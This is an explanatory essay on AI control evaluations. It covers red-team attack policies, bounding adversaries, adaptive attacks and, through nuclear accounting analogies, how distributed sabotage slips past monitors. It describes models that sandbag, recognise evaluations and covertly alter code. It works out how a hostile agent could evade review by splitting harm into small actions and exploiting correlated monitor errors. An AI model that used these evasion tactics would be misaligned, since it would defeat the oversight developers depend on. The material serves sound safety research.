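# Red-team attack policies for distributed sabotage in AI control evaluations

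## What a control evaluation tests and why it needs an attacker

A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would limit the harm from an AI agent if the agent were hostile. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can run programs, edit files, send messages and work through a long task with little supervision. Testers therefore have to look for harmful actions, not just the harmful text that is the concern with a plain language model. Such actions may take shape only over many steps and several tools, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. If an agent gave courteous answers while leaking data through one of its tools, a tester would have to check its actions to find the leak.

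AI agents already work in positions where sabotage would matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the risks from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and its *June 2026 progress report* records that agents did significant engineering work at AI companies. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes heavy internal use of the model Claude Opus 4.6 for coding and generating data, sometimes with no human operator present. An agent in that position writes part of the code its developer depends on, so it would have many chances to do harm if it meant to.

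### Assuming the worst for the sake of the test

Shlegeris and Greenblatt (2024), in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, argue for taking seriously the possibility that a model is secretly working against its developer. Their essay for Redwood Research, the group that introduced AI control as a research direction, distinguishes two defences. Alignment means making sure that the model is not working against its developer. Control means making sure that the developer stays safe even if it is. With both in place, a catastrophe requires both to fail.

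The approach comes from corporate security. A careful company cannot establish that every employee is loyal, so it designs its systems to withstand a few who are not. *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care* (Shlegeris, 2025) likewise treats AI systems as potential insider threats. An "untrusted" model is one that is capable enough to do serious harm and whose good intentions nobody has established. A developer can use the label without believing that the model is malicious. In 2024, Shlegeris and Greenblatt knew of only one way to be confident that a model could be trusted, which was to show that it was too weak to scheme. They put GPT-4 in that class, but more capable models cannot be cleared this way.

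Researchers also study whether models misbehave of their own accord. In the summer of 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues published case studies of agents covertly changing code and assisting fraud in simulated high-stakes settings. Such work measures propensity, or what a model tends to do, but a model may recognise the test. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reported Anthropic's concern that its models may notice evaluations more consistently than researchers believe and may change their behaviour when they do. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore have good intentions, or it may be waiting until it is not observed.

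Evaluators can run a control evaluation without deciding between those explanations. It measures a model's ability to get past the safeguards, regardless of its inclination to try, following the definition of control in Redwood Research's *AI Control*. The evaluators instruct or train the model to attack and see how far it gets. They must still account for sandbagging, deliberate underperformance by the model, because a model could hide its skill at attacking just as it could hide its motives. But they can try to draw out that skill through training, and no comparable procedure exists for revealing its motives.

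Developers' public risk assessments usually rely on both kinds of evidence. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 to be very low, citing the model's limited ability to carry out complex sabotage undetected, the safeguards around it, and moderate confidence that it had no consistent dangerous goals. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Evidence that a model has dangerous goals would not by itself invalidate the result of a control evaluation, because evaluators assume such goals from the start.

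### Red team and blue team

A control evaluation is a game between two teams. The blue team runs the safeguards, which may include automated monitors, human reviewers and limits on what the agent can reach. The red team plays the attacker. It looks for strategies by which the untrusted model could cause an unacceptable outcome, then prompts or trains the model to carry them out. The result is an attack policy, a rule for when and how to act harmfully. The evaluators run this policy against the safeguards and measure the harm they fail to prevent. Shlegeris and Greenblatt count catching the agent in the act as a win for the blue team, because a developer with proof of an attack has strong grounds to shut the model down.

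Control evaluations make assumptions that favour the attacker. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* lists them: the model is always hostile, knows the safeguards fully, coordinates with all its copies, and can restrain itself to attacking exactly once in 10,000 opportunities. The red team can study the kinds of tasks involved and practise against the monitors, but it cannot see the specific test tasks, where the model has to produce each harmful action itself. So the evaluators assume the attacker plans well and measure how well the model carries out the plan. Cryptographers follow a similar rule when they design a cipher to stay secure against an enemy who knows everything about it except the key.

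According to the same essay, these assumptions together probably do not describe most of the danger. The first models to pose a catastrophic risk may be less coherent than this, and a test built around a flawless planner will understate the value of cheap safeguards that would work well against a less coherent model. Redwood defends the assumptions on the grounds that the abilities involved are hard to measure. For example, training a model to misbehave at a precise rate will probably teach it to do so, which reveals little about whether it already could. This seems a sound defence of a test meant to set an upper limit on harm, but it is less help to a developer deciding which safeguards to pay for.

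### The four steps

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* breaks an evaluation of this type into four steps: choose a risk metric, build a proxy task, elicit capabilities, and extrapolate. Its worked example is *Adaptive Deployment of Untrusted LLMs Reduces Distributed Threats*, a study in which models write software and the harm is backdoors, which are hidden flaws that could let an intruder in later.

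In a hypothetical case, an agent does 1,000 tasks a month for a company. It can do at most one small unit of harm in each task, and the company suffers serious damage if 50 units build up within the month. Reviewers have time to examine 50 tasks, or 5% of the total.

The evaluators choose a **risk metric**, which is the quantity they want to limit. In the backdoor study, it was proportional to the number of backdoors a model inserts over a whole deployment. In the invented case, it is the number of units that get through in a month, with a threshold of 50. A careless choice of metric can decide the result in advance. If the company asked only whether any single task caused serious damage, the answer would be no every month, whatever the agent did.

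Evaluators don't want to let an agent attack the real company, so they build a similar task as a proxy. In the backdoor study, the proxy was a set of software problems on which untrusted models tried to insert backdoors with monitoring and other safeguards in place. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) warns that a proxy can be too narrow. A freer setting may allow approaches that no evaluator tried. In the invented case, a proxy of 20 tasks would be useless because 50 units do not fit into it.

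In the elicitation step, the red team gets the strongest attack it can out of the model. In the backdoor study it did this by prompting. Redwood Research describes the step as replacing the model the evaluators cannot trust with a "bounding adversary", a stand-in at least as dangerous as the original. If the stand-in can do no more than 30 units of harm in a month, neither can the real model, provided the stand-in really is at least as dangerous.

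**Extrapolate.** Finally, the evaluators apply the result to the real deployment. Suppose the proxy had 200 tasks and 6 units got through. At the same rate, 1,000 tasks would yield 30 units, which is under 50. If the company then doubled the agent's workload, the total would rise to 60. Redwood therefore restricts the argument to fixed deployments and recommends repeating the evaluation as conditions change.

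Simple scaling also assumes that the agent would attack at the same rate in real life, but a calculating attacker could choose a different rate. The backdoor study therefore used game theory to find the attacker's best rate, which took heavy numerical computation. Redwood Research calls it basically absurd to think that a model could work this out in its head, but defends the choice, arguing that no other assumption about the attacker's behaviour is as principled as assuming the best available strategy.

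Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound, a score that the model will not exceed in deployment, while *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* treats evaluation results as lower bounds. The two descriptions are compatible because the result itself is a lower bound, and treating it as an upper bound requires a further argument. A red team that gets 30 units through has shown that the model can do at least 30. To say that the model can do at most 30, someone has to argue that there was no better attack to find. Shlegeris and Greenblatt give a rough estimate of the risk that such an argument is wrong. If a control evaluation gave a chance of catastrophe under 1% for scheming models, they would put the real figure at more like 5% to 20%, because the evaluation itself may have failed. Those numbers are their judgement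 and not a measurement, but they attribute most of the risk to the possibility that the evaluation failed.

### One large harm or many small ones

The attacker in the invented case could reach 50 units, if the task allowed it, through one action that does all the damage or through 50 actions that each do one unit. A concentrated attack does harm through one or a few actions, each serious in itself, while distributed sabotage does harm that adds up from many actions, each of which looks harmless or minor alone. *Control OSWorld* (2026) makes much the same distinction between concentrated threats and "diffuse" control, which deals with threats that develop over a longer time, and places itself and many existing test settings on the concentrated side.

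Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report distinguishes two ways a model might undermine safety research. In diffuse sabotage, the model very often does slightly worse than it could, for example by writing slow code or suggesting unpromising ideas. Anthropic classes this as high in frequency and low in complexity. In targeted sabotage, the model tampers with a few well-chosen experiments, which is low in frequency and high in complexity. Anthropic rated its monitoring as a moderate protection against targeted sabotage but a weak one against diffuse sabotage. Its main reassurance about diffuse sabotage was that the model seemed to lack the inclination, a factor it rated as strong. A control evaluation assumes the model is hostile, so it can't rely on that factor.

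Monitoring struggles partly because of the false alarm rate, meaning how often a check flags harmless behaviour. Suppose the company runs an automated check on all 1,000 tasks and sends whatever it flags to the reviewers, who have time for 50 tasks. In a month with 50 harmful tasks and 950 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 5% would produce about 48 mistaken flags. To leave room for real cases, the company must make the check less sensitive. This is less of a problem when the harm is concentrated, because a less sensitive check is more likely to catch a grave action than a small harm.

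Examining actions one at a time has another limit, which better reviewers would not remove. Honest agents make mistakes, and sabotage can look the same. Suppose an honest agent leaves faults in 100 of its 1,000 tasks. If a hostile agent adds identical-looking faults to 50 of the other tasks, a random sample of 50 tasks will contain 7.5 faults on average instead of 5. The reviewers can examine each fault carefully and find an innocent explanation every time, even though the sabotage has seriously damaged the company.

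Checking the month's total instead means comparing the 150 faults with the 100 that an honest agent would have left. This can raise the alarm without identifying a single guilty action. But it would miss one disastrous action among the usual 100 faults, which the other test detects well, because the count would rise only to 101. It also requires estimating the total and knowing what the honest figure would have been. The total is hard to estimate from a small sample, because chance alone often turns five faults into seven. Anthropic notes that a model sabotaging research in this way would have to keep its rate of poor work close to what its performance elsewhere would predict to avoid prompting an investigation. This constrains the attacker, but research areas differ in difficulty, and the company was not confident that it could detect the sabotage just by seeing worse results in some of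 them.

### Why the attacker decides the result

Suppose one red team builds an attack policy whose harmful actions all follow the same recognisable pattern. The reviewers spot the pattern early, and the total for the month is 10 units. Another red team, using the same model against the same safeguards, varies its actions and reaches 60 units. A developer that hired only the first team would report a comfortable margin.

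*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) argues that a red team's failure is strong evidence of safety only if the red team is better at subverting the safeguards than the model would be. A red team can retry after a failed attack, whereas a model whose real attempt fails will probably be caught. But the paper reports no known method for reliably showing that a red team is more capable than the model. Comparing attackers with one another is easier. *Evaluating red team and blue team capability for AI control* proposes Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, for both sides, but such ratings cannot cover attackers that nobody has built. The paper warns that its own elicitation was probably insufficient.

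Developers have voiced the same doubt about their own tests. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) states that the company lacked high confidence in its elicitation of sabotage abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the following year, the company did not rely on that model's result on a test of sabotage strategy because it had too little confidence in its elicitation. A low figure for harm is not enough to tell whether the safeguards are strong or the attack was weak.

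## What makes an attack policy strong

An attack is weak only compared with a stronger one, so evaluators need a way to define the strongest possible attack. Game theorists and developers of game-playing programs have worked on the same problem for decades, and most of their vocabulary applies here.

### Policies, attacks and plans

Formally, an attack policy is a function that takes the agent's history, meaning everything the agent has seen and done so far, and returns the next action or a set of probabilities for the possible next actions. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) defines policies for games such as poker in this way and restricts the input to what the player has observed. The same restriction applies to a hostile agent, which can't act on a reviewer's decision that never reaches it. For most histories, an attack policy will output honest work.

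A single attack is the result of running the policy once. At the company whose agent does 1,000 tasks a month, the same policy might do 30 units of harm one month and 5 the next, only because different tasks came in. A log of either month records what the agent did in the situations that arose, but not what it would have done in others, so evaluators have to run the policy many times to judge it.

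Unlike a policy, a written plan also fixes the actions in advance. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of how programs learn by trial and error, illustrates the difference with an example of two moves, each up or down. Going down first always earns 20. Going up first leads to one of two places with equal probability. In one, moving up again earns 30 and moving down earns nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed. A plan that starts with "up" sets the second move before the outcome of the first is known, so it earns 15 on average. The best plan therefore goes down first and earns 20. A policy can base the second move on where the first one led, so it can go up first and earn 30 every time.

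A plan can include conditions, and a plan with a condition for every situation is a policy. But there are far more policies than plans without conditions. Suppose an agent has ten tasks, can do harm or not in each, and sees one yes-or-no signal after each task. It has 1,024 plans without conditions, while the number of policies has 308 digits. A red team can't try every policy, so it has to search.

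### The best response to a given defence

U(π, d) is the expected harm when policy π is used against defence d, averaged over chance events such as which tasks arrive and which the reviewers pick. In this example, the company can choose between two defences, and serious damage still begins at 50 units a month. The figures are invented.

| Attack policy | Harm against defence 1 | Harm against defence 2 | Average |
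|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 10 | 35 |
| C | 20 | 55 | 37.5 |

The company installs defence 1. A red team that wants a good all-round attacker chooses policy A, measures 40 units of harm and reports that the company is safe. Policy B has the worst average of the three, but it does 60 units of harm against defence 1. B is the **best response** to defence 1, meaning the policy with the highest U against it. An upper bound on harm has to cover the best response, even if that policy does badly against other defences.

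The worst case is 60 units under defence 1 and 55 under defence 2, so a blue team that must commit to one of them should choose defence 2. It can do better by tossing a coin each month to choose between them, provided the agent can't learn the result. Each attack policy then does the average of its harm under the two defences, and the highest such average is 40 units. This is the **minimax value**, the lowest worst-case harm the blue team can guarantee when it can choose at random. In game theory, a defence's exploitability is its worst case minus the minimax value, which is 20 units for defence 1.

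Policies like B also exist in practice. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes an opponent trained specifically against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though its training used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It also lost to human amateurs, so a ranking of Go players by average results would have put it near the bottom.

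Nobody can compute the exact best response in a game as large as Go, let alone for an agent that writes software, so the best policy a red team has found gives only a lower bound on how well an attacker could do. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) shows how loose such a bound can be. One test opponent matched every bet regardless of its cards. The best response to it wins about 50 big blinds a hand (the big blind is a forced opening bet). Against this same opponent, the paper's search method, which looks one action ahead, won nothing when it could only fold or match bets, 34 big blinds a hand when it could also raise, and 49 when it had to wait for the third of the four betting rounds before raising. The method also won several big blinds a hand from leading poker programs that had finished within 0.024 of a big blind of each other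 in competition.

No single search method is always the strongest. Timbers and colleagues used a simplified version of poker to compare Lisý and Bowling's method with their own, which learns from practice games. Against an opponent that matched every bet, the older method found 99% of the possible gain and the newer one 69%. Against an opponent that played at random, the older method found 65% and the newer one 99%. A red team with the budget for several methods should run them all and keep the highest result.

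In a control evaluation, only the policies that the model M is capable of matter. We call this set Π(M). The elicitation shortfall is the highest U that any policy in Π(M) achieves against the defence, minus the U of the best policy the red team found. If the model is capable of B and the red team found only A, the shortfall is 20 units, and the company reports a U of 40 when the true value is 60. The shortfall can also be negative if people on the red team devise B for a model capable of at most A, in which case the company overstates its risk.

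The effort needed to find an attack is also worth recording. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one hidden losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest measuring how much training it takes to learn the exploit. An evaluator could likewise report how long the red team took to find its best policy.

### Why the attacker must come second

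Suppose the red team in the table commits to policy B before the blue team has chosen a defence. The blue team picks defence 2, measures 10 units of harm and passes easily, but policy C would do 55 units of harm against the same defence. The measured harm is low only because the blue team chose its defence in response to the attack, when the red team should have chosen its attack in response to the defence.

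Security researchers distinguish fixed attacks, designed without regard to the defence, from adaptive attacks, which are fitted to it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence has been completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. If the blue team then changes the defence, the red team has to start again. Wang and colleagues did this with the Go program KataGo. They patched it against their first opponent, then trained a second opponent against the patched version, and the second opponent learned a completely different strategy. It won all 1,048 games when the patched program played without looking ahead, and 95.7% of games when the program searched deeply enough to play far above human level.

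Fixing the defence's policy also makes it easier to search for a strong attack policy, because the game becomes a single-player problem to which the red team can apply ordinary reinforcement learning.

When a red team has several attacks, Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each test case by the attack that works best on it, instead of picking the attack with the best average. If two attacks each succeed in a different half of the cases, either one alone scores 50% and the pair scores 100%. For an AI agent, 100% is a fair score only if the agent can tell which kind of case it is in before it acts, because a policy's only input is the history.

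Nuclear regulators also fit their test attacks to the defence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages mock assaults on each commercial nuclear power site every three years. Inspectors design them after reviewing the site's security plan and earlier inspection reports, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. Before September 2001, the attackers often included the plant's own guards, which made the tests inconsistent. The NRC now requires attackers to be trained to its standards and keeps them separate from the defenders.

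### The record of image classifiers

Image classifiers, programs that name what is in a picture, provide the longest record of how fitted attacks affect published results. An attacker can make a classifier give the wrong name by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences' developers claimed, without mathematical proof, that they would withstand an attacker with full knowledge of them. Attackers usually find damaging changes to an image by using the gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the model's answer. Seven of the defences disrupted the gradient calculation, which made damaging changes harder to find but did not remove them. Against attacks designed for each defence, six of the seven failed completely and one failed partly. One defence's accuracy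 fell from 80% under its developers' own attack to 30% under the new one. The training method it was built on achieved about 50% without it.

By 2020, nearly all such papers included a test with fitted attacks, compared with almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen recent defences they examined. Developers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, or aimed their attack at a goal that didn't quite match success. Some defences failed only partially; one fell to 0% accuracy, but another fell from 55% to 37% at a false alarm rate of 5%. The thirteen were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so they don't give a failure rate for the whole field.

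Tramèr and colleagues propose an informal theorem that for any proposed attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. They also held that nobody could automate fitting attacks to defences. That now looks too strong, since an AI agent in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) broke some real defences, though only 9 of 51.

Work on language models since 2025 shows the same pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports fitted attacks that fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), fitting raised the highest success rate, averaged across defences, from 21.7% to 41.8% on one model.

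Some image defences have held up, but they have limitations. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), training a classifier on attacked images still helps, but it scales poorly to large models and reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. Defences with a mathematical guarantee typically cover only changes even smaller than imperceptible ones.

Someone attacking a classifier can try thousands of changes and see each result immediately, while a red team in a control evaluation may have to wait through a long task to learn whether its policy worked. This difference probably matters, because it makes fitting an attack slower and more expensive, and a red team more likely to stop early. The reason to distrust a pass against a fixed attack still applies to control evaluations, even though the failure rates for image defences don't.

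### The bounding adversary

Even a fitted attack may be weaker than the strongest attack the model could carry out, in which case it can't serve as the bounding adversary that the elicitation step requires. In the notation above, a policy β bounds model M under defence d if U(β, d) ≥ U(π, d) for every π in Π(M).

An attack policy's strength is defined relative to a defence. In the table, B is more dangerous than A under defence 1 (60 units to 40) but much less dangerous under defence 2 (10 to 40). A company that has shown that its red team can attack as effectively as the model under one set of safeguards therefore has to show it again when it changes the safeguards.

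Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of bounding adversary. A human-bounding adversary stands in for people who might misuse the model, for example by giving it new tools or training it further. Evaluators can check whether a red team is an adequate stand-in by comparing its labour and skill with those of the people it represents. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more of both than a few terrorists acting alone. This comparison does not work for larger groups, and Redwood doubts that a developer could build a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community.

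The other kind, which Redwood calls generalization-bounding, stands in for the model itself. A model may behave harmlessly in every test but dangerously in deployment, because something there triggers the behaviour or because it was sandbagging in the tests. The developer therefore builds a version of the model that represents the worst it might do. To check this version, someone has to argue that prompting or training has removed whatever was holding the model back, because counting contractors doesn't help.

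A single evaluation may need both kinds. In the invented company, the users are its own staff and the concern is the agent, so the evaluation relies almost entirely on the generalization-bounding kind, which is also harder to justify.

### Limiting the attacker to what the model can do

*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) criticizes game theory for assuming that the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible, which makes the analyst pay for expensive protection. In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) modelled attacks on computer systems as games and found that a learning defender could do worse by preparing for the worst case than by preparing for the most probable one.

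It is still worth looking for the worst case, because random testing can miss rare failures that an attacker would seek out. As *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out, a system that fails once in a billion tries has less than a 0.1% chance of failing during a million random trials. Testers could easily mistake it for one that never fails.

But the worst case only needs to include possible attackers. Security researchers write a threat model, which according to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a control evaluation, the capabilities and knowledge determine which policies belong in Π(M).

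Knowledge of the safeguards can by itself greatly change an agent's chance of escaping detection. Suppose that the agent does harm in 50 of its 1,000 tasks, and that reviewers read 50 tasks at random and recognise harm whenever they see it. An agent that knows which tasks they will read can do harm only in the others and never be caught. An agent that knows only how the reviewers draw their sample has about a 7% chance of escaping detection. This second agent still has full knowledge of the safeguards in the sense used by Athalye and colleagues, whose attacker knows everything about the defence except how its random choices will turn out.

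Nuclear security has a procedure for setting such limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises states to write a "design basis threat", a description of the adversary that a plant must be able to withstand. The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) recommends a combination of traits that could realistically occur in one adversary, rather than simply the most extreme traits of several. It also advises planners not to exclude an adversary because existing security would stop it, since an operator might later remove that security, and to hesitate before excluding a highly capable one just because it seems to lack a motive. Planners may then raise the assumed capabilities to allow for uncertainty.

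Red teams could borrow most of this. A policy belongs in the set even if the current monitor would catch it, because the company may replace that monitor. A policy that requires the agent to read the reviewers' private list belongs only if the agent might gain access to the list.

Which attack policies evaluators include in the set can change which defence a company chooses. With all three policies included, the worst case is 60 units of harm under defence 1 and 55 under defence 2, so defence 2 is better. If the model can't carry out policy B, the worst case under defence 1 drops to 40, and defence 1 becomes the better choice. A company that still includes B out of caution will choose defence 2 and risk up to 55 units of harm when it could have limited the harm to 40. The complaint about pessimism is right in this case, although the company's reported worst case is still a valid upper bound.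 If the company instead excludes B when the model can carry it out, it will choose defence 1 and report a worst case of 40 when the actual worst case is 60.

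## Spreading harm over many actions

An attack policy that has to do 50 units of harm in a month might do it in one action or in 50. The stronger choice depends on how the risk of detection changes with the size of an action and on whether the checks on different actions tend to fail together.

### When dividing the harm backfires

Suppose every harmful action has the same probability p of detection, whatever its size, and the checks are independent. An attacker who takes n actions escapes detection with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 2%, an attacker who takes 50 actions has about a 64% chance of being caught. An attacker who could do the same total harm in a single action at 2% risk would be less likely to be caught doing so. Random sampling works this way, which is why an agent with 50 harmful tasks had only about a 7% chance of escaping the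 company's reviewers in the previous section.

More harmful actions are usually easier to recognise. If the checks would catch a single action causing 50 units of harm 90% of the time, 50 small actions, each with a 2% chance of being caught, are safer for the attacker. They stay safer until the chance for each one reaches about 4.5%.

Let r(s) be the risk of detection for an action of size s, and define h(s) = −ln(1 − r(s)), a measure of risk that adds up over independent actions. Dividing a total of 50 units into n equal actions gives a combined risk of n × h(50/n) on this measure. Dividing helps the attacker if h grows faster than in proportion to size, hurts if it grows more slowly, and makes no difference if it grows in proportion. The table shows the chance of detection in three invented cases, each starting from 90% for a single large action.

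| How h grows with size | 1 action of 50 units | 2 actions of 25 | 50 actions of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| In proportion | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| With the square | 90% | 68% | 4.5% |

An attacker's overall risk of being caught depends as much on whether the checks are independent as on the size of the risk for each action. Suppose one monitor reads every task, and there is a 2% chance that it can recognise the attacker's kind of harm. It catches every instance if it can and none otherwise. Each action then has a 2% chance of being caught, and the chance that at least one of 50 actions is caught is also 2%, compared with 64% if the checks were independent.

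Nuclear inspectors have the best-developed theory of an attacker who exploits both effects. In a factory that handles tonnes of plutonium, someone might steal it in amounts small enough to fall within the measurement error. Kikuchi (2017), in *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material*, argues that slow theft by an insider needs its own quantitative and timely detection system.

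### Material unaccounted for

A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium. Nobody can count plutonium in solution the way one counts fuel rods, so inspectors keep accounts, as a bank's auditors would. For each period they take the opening inventory, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the closing inventory. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

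MUF = opening inventory + inputs − outputs − closing inventory

With perfect measurements and no loss, MUF would be zero. Real measurements have errors, so MUF is almost never zero, and the inspector has to decide how large it must be before it justifies an alarm. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, treat this as a statistical test. The inspector picks a false alarm rate, which fixes the threshold. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and someone removes an amount M (which from here on means the amount lost, not the model), the chance of detection is

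Φ(M/σ − u)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The false alarm rate determines u, which is 1.645 when the rate is 5%.

The report's example is a model plant that processes 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 10 tonnes of plutonium, and closes its accounts every five working days. For one such period, σ is about 4 kg. A thief who takes 13.2 kg in that period has a 95% chance of being detected. The chance is 50% if the loss equals the threshold, about 6.6 kg. (The report mistakenly prints 1.8 kg here, but its own formula gives 6.6 kg.) The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium, which it calls a "significant quantity", as enough for a bomb. By the same formula, the test would detect a theft of 8 kg in one period about 64% of the time.

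If the thief instead takes the 13.2 kg over 60 periods, at 0.22 kg each, the chance of an alarm in any one period rises from the 5% false alarm rate to about 5.6%. An inspector who looks at each period separately has almost no evidence of theft.

### The worst pattern, and the best test against it

The inspector can also combine the periods, but the best way to combine them depends on how the thief has spread the loss, which the inspector doesn't know. Avenhaus and colleagues solve this as a game.

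Let m be the list of losses in each period, adding up to M. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the balances, which records how large the error in each period tends to be and how far the errors in each pair of periods move together. If the inspector knew m, the Neyman–Pearson lemma would give the best test for a given false alarm rate. This test multiplies each period's balance by the matching entry of Σ⁻¹m, adds the results, and compares the sum with a threshold. It detects the loss with probability Φ(√(m′Σ⁻¹m) − u).

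A thief who expects this will choose the m that makes m′Σ⁻¹m as small as possible while still adding up to M. The answer is

m* = M × Σe / (e′Σe)

where e is a list of ones. In words, the thief takes more in periods whose errors move closely with the error in the total. In the model plant the periods are so alike that m* is nearly constant, with about 1% more in the first and last periods than in the others.

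If we put m* into the inspector's best test, the weights Σ⁻¹m* all come out equal. So the inspector should just add up the balances. When they are added, each intermediate inventory appears twice, once as the closing figure of one period and once, with the opposite sign, as the opening figure of the next, and it cancels. What remains is a single balance from the first day to the last, as though nobody had taken the inventories in between. The chance of detection is

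Φ(M/√(e′Σe) − u)

and e′Σe is simply the variance of the total.

This figure is guaranteed because the overall balance depends only on how much is missing, so the thief cannot change the chance of detection by rearranging the loss. No other test does better against m*, so none can offer a higher guarantee. This is an exact minimax solution of the kind introduced in the previous section.

The drawback is that the inspector has to wait until the end. In the model plant, 60 periods are 300 working days, or a year and a half of operation, and by then the plutonium could be in a weapon. The IAEA aims to detect an abrupt removal within a month. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* states in its abstract that inspectors cannot have both the most sensitive and the most timely detection.

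In an example with two periods, the total loss is 19.89 kg and the overall false alarm rate is 5%. One option is to test each period separately. Neighbouring balances share an inventory and some measurement errors, so Avenhaus and colleagues first adjust the second balance for the information already in the first, which makes the two independent.

| Test | Loss split evenly | All lost in the second period |
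|---|---|---|
| Period by period (adjusted balances) | 88% | 99.9% |
| Overall balance, at the end | 95% | 95% |
| Running total, checked after each period | 93.6% | 92.6% |

The period-by-period test is excellent at catching a thief who takes everything at once, so it looks best when an evaluator considers only that kind of thief. When the thief spreads the theft evenly across periods, the test misses 12% of losses, while a test of the overall balance misses 5%. Testing the running total is a compromise that can raise the alarm halfway through, and in this example checking early raises the miss rate by only a couple of percentage points.

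### Why repeated errors do not average out

Random errors partly cancel over the model plant's 60 periods of measurements, but the total is still imprecise, with a standard deviation of 154.38 kg.

Nearly all of this comes from measuring the incoming solution. The plant measures three batches a day, each containing 16.73 kg of plutonium. Each measurement has a 1% random error, which varies from batch to batch, and a 1% systematic error, which stays the same because nobody recalibrates the instrument. Over 60 periods, the plant measures 900 batches. The random errors add up to a standard deviation of about 5 kg, because they grow only with the square root of the number of batches. The systematic error grows in proportion to the number of batches and reaches about 150 kg, 30 times as much.

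If the plant recalibrated its instruments after every period, and the systematic errors in the inventory measurements were negligible, the standard deviation of the total would be 20.8 kg. Each measurement would be no more precise than before, but the errors would no longer be the same from one period to the next.

Recalibration greatly reduces what a patient thief can take. The inspector is guaranteed a 95% chance of detecting a loss of about 68 kg with recalibration, but only of about 508 kg without it. Dividing the loss helps the thief in both cases. A loss of 13.2 kg would be detected 95% of the time if it were taken in a single period. Spread over 60 periods, it has a 6% chance of detection with persistent errors and about 16% with recalibration. The amount a thief can hide grows with the square root of the number of periods when errors are independent, and in proportion to the number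 of periods when the error is shared.

The invented company would have the same trouble if an automated monitor scored the harm in each of its 1,000 tasks. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the error in the month's total has a standard deviation of about 32 units. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would then detect 50 units of evenly spread harm 47% of the time, whereas a single action worth 50 units would stand out at once. The monitor might also misjudge the company's kind of work in the same direction every time. If that shared error has a standard deviation of 0.1 unit per task, it adds up to 100 units over 1,000 tasks, and a test with the same false alarm rate would detect the spread harm only 12% of the time.

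Money spent on reading each task more carefully would be mostly wasted, because halving the independent error only raises detection from 12.1% to 12.5%. Removing the shared error would bring it back to 47%. The closest equivalent to recalibration would be to have skilled people score a fresh sample of tasks each month and correct the monitor against their scores. This would fail to the extent that those people make the same systematic errors as the monitor.

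### What different tests catch

Avenhaus and colleagues then compared practical tests on the 60-period plant, with persistent errors and a total false alarm rate of 5%. They could not derive a worst pattern that accounted for both detection and speed, so they chose nine plausible ones. In three of them the loss runs for 40 consecutive periods, in three it comes in two bursts of six periods, and in the last three it occurs every fifth period, eight times. They also included a constant loss in all 60 periods, which is close to the theoretical worst pattern.

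Two of the tests show the contrast best. One tracks the running total. The other adds up the differences between each balance and the value predicted from earlier balances, so it is sensitive to change. The figures are the probabilities of detecting a 50 kg loss.

| Loss pattern | Running total | Change-sensitive test |
|---|---|---|
| 40 periods in a row | 6–12% | 96–99.9% |
| Two bursts of six periods | 6–9% | 99.9% |
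| Every fifth period, eight times | 6–9% | 94.5–99.9% |
| All 60 periods | 8.5% | 5.3% |

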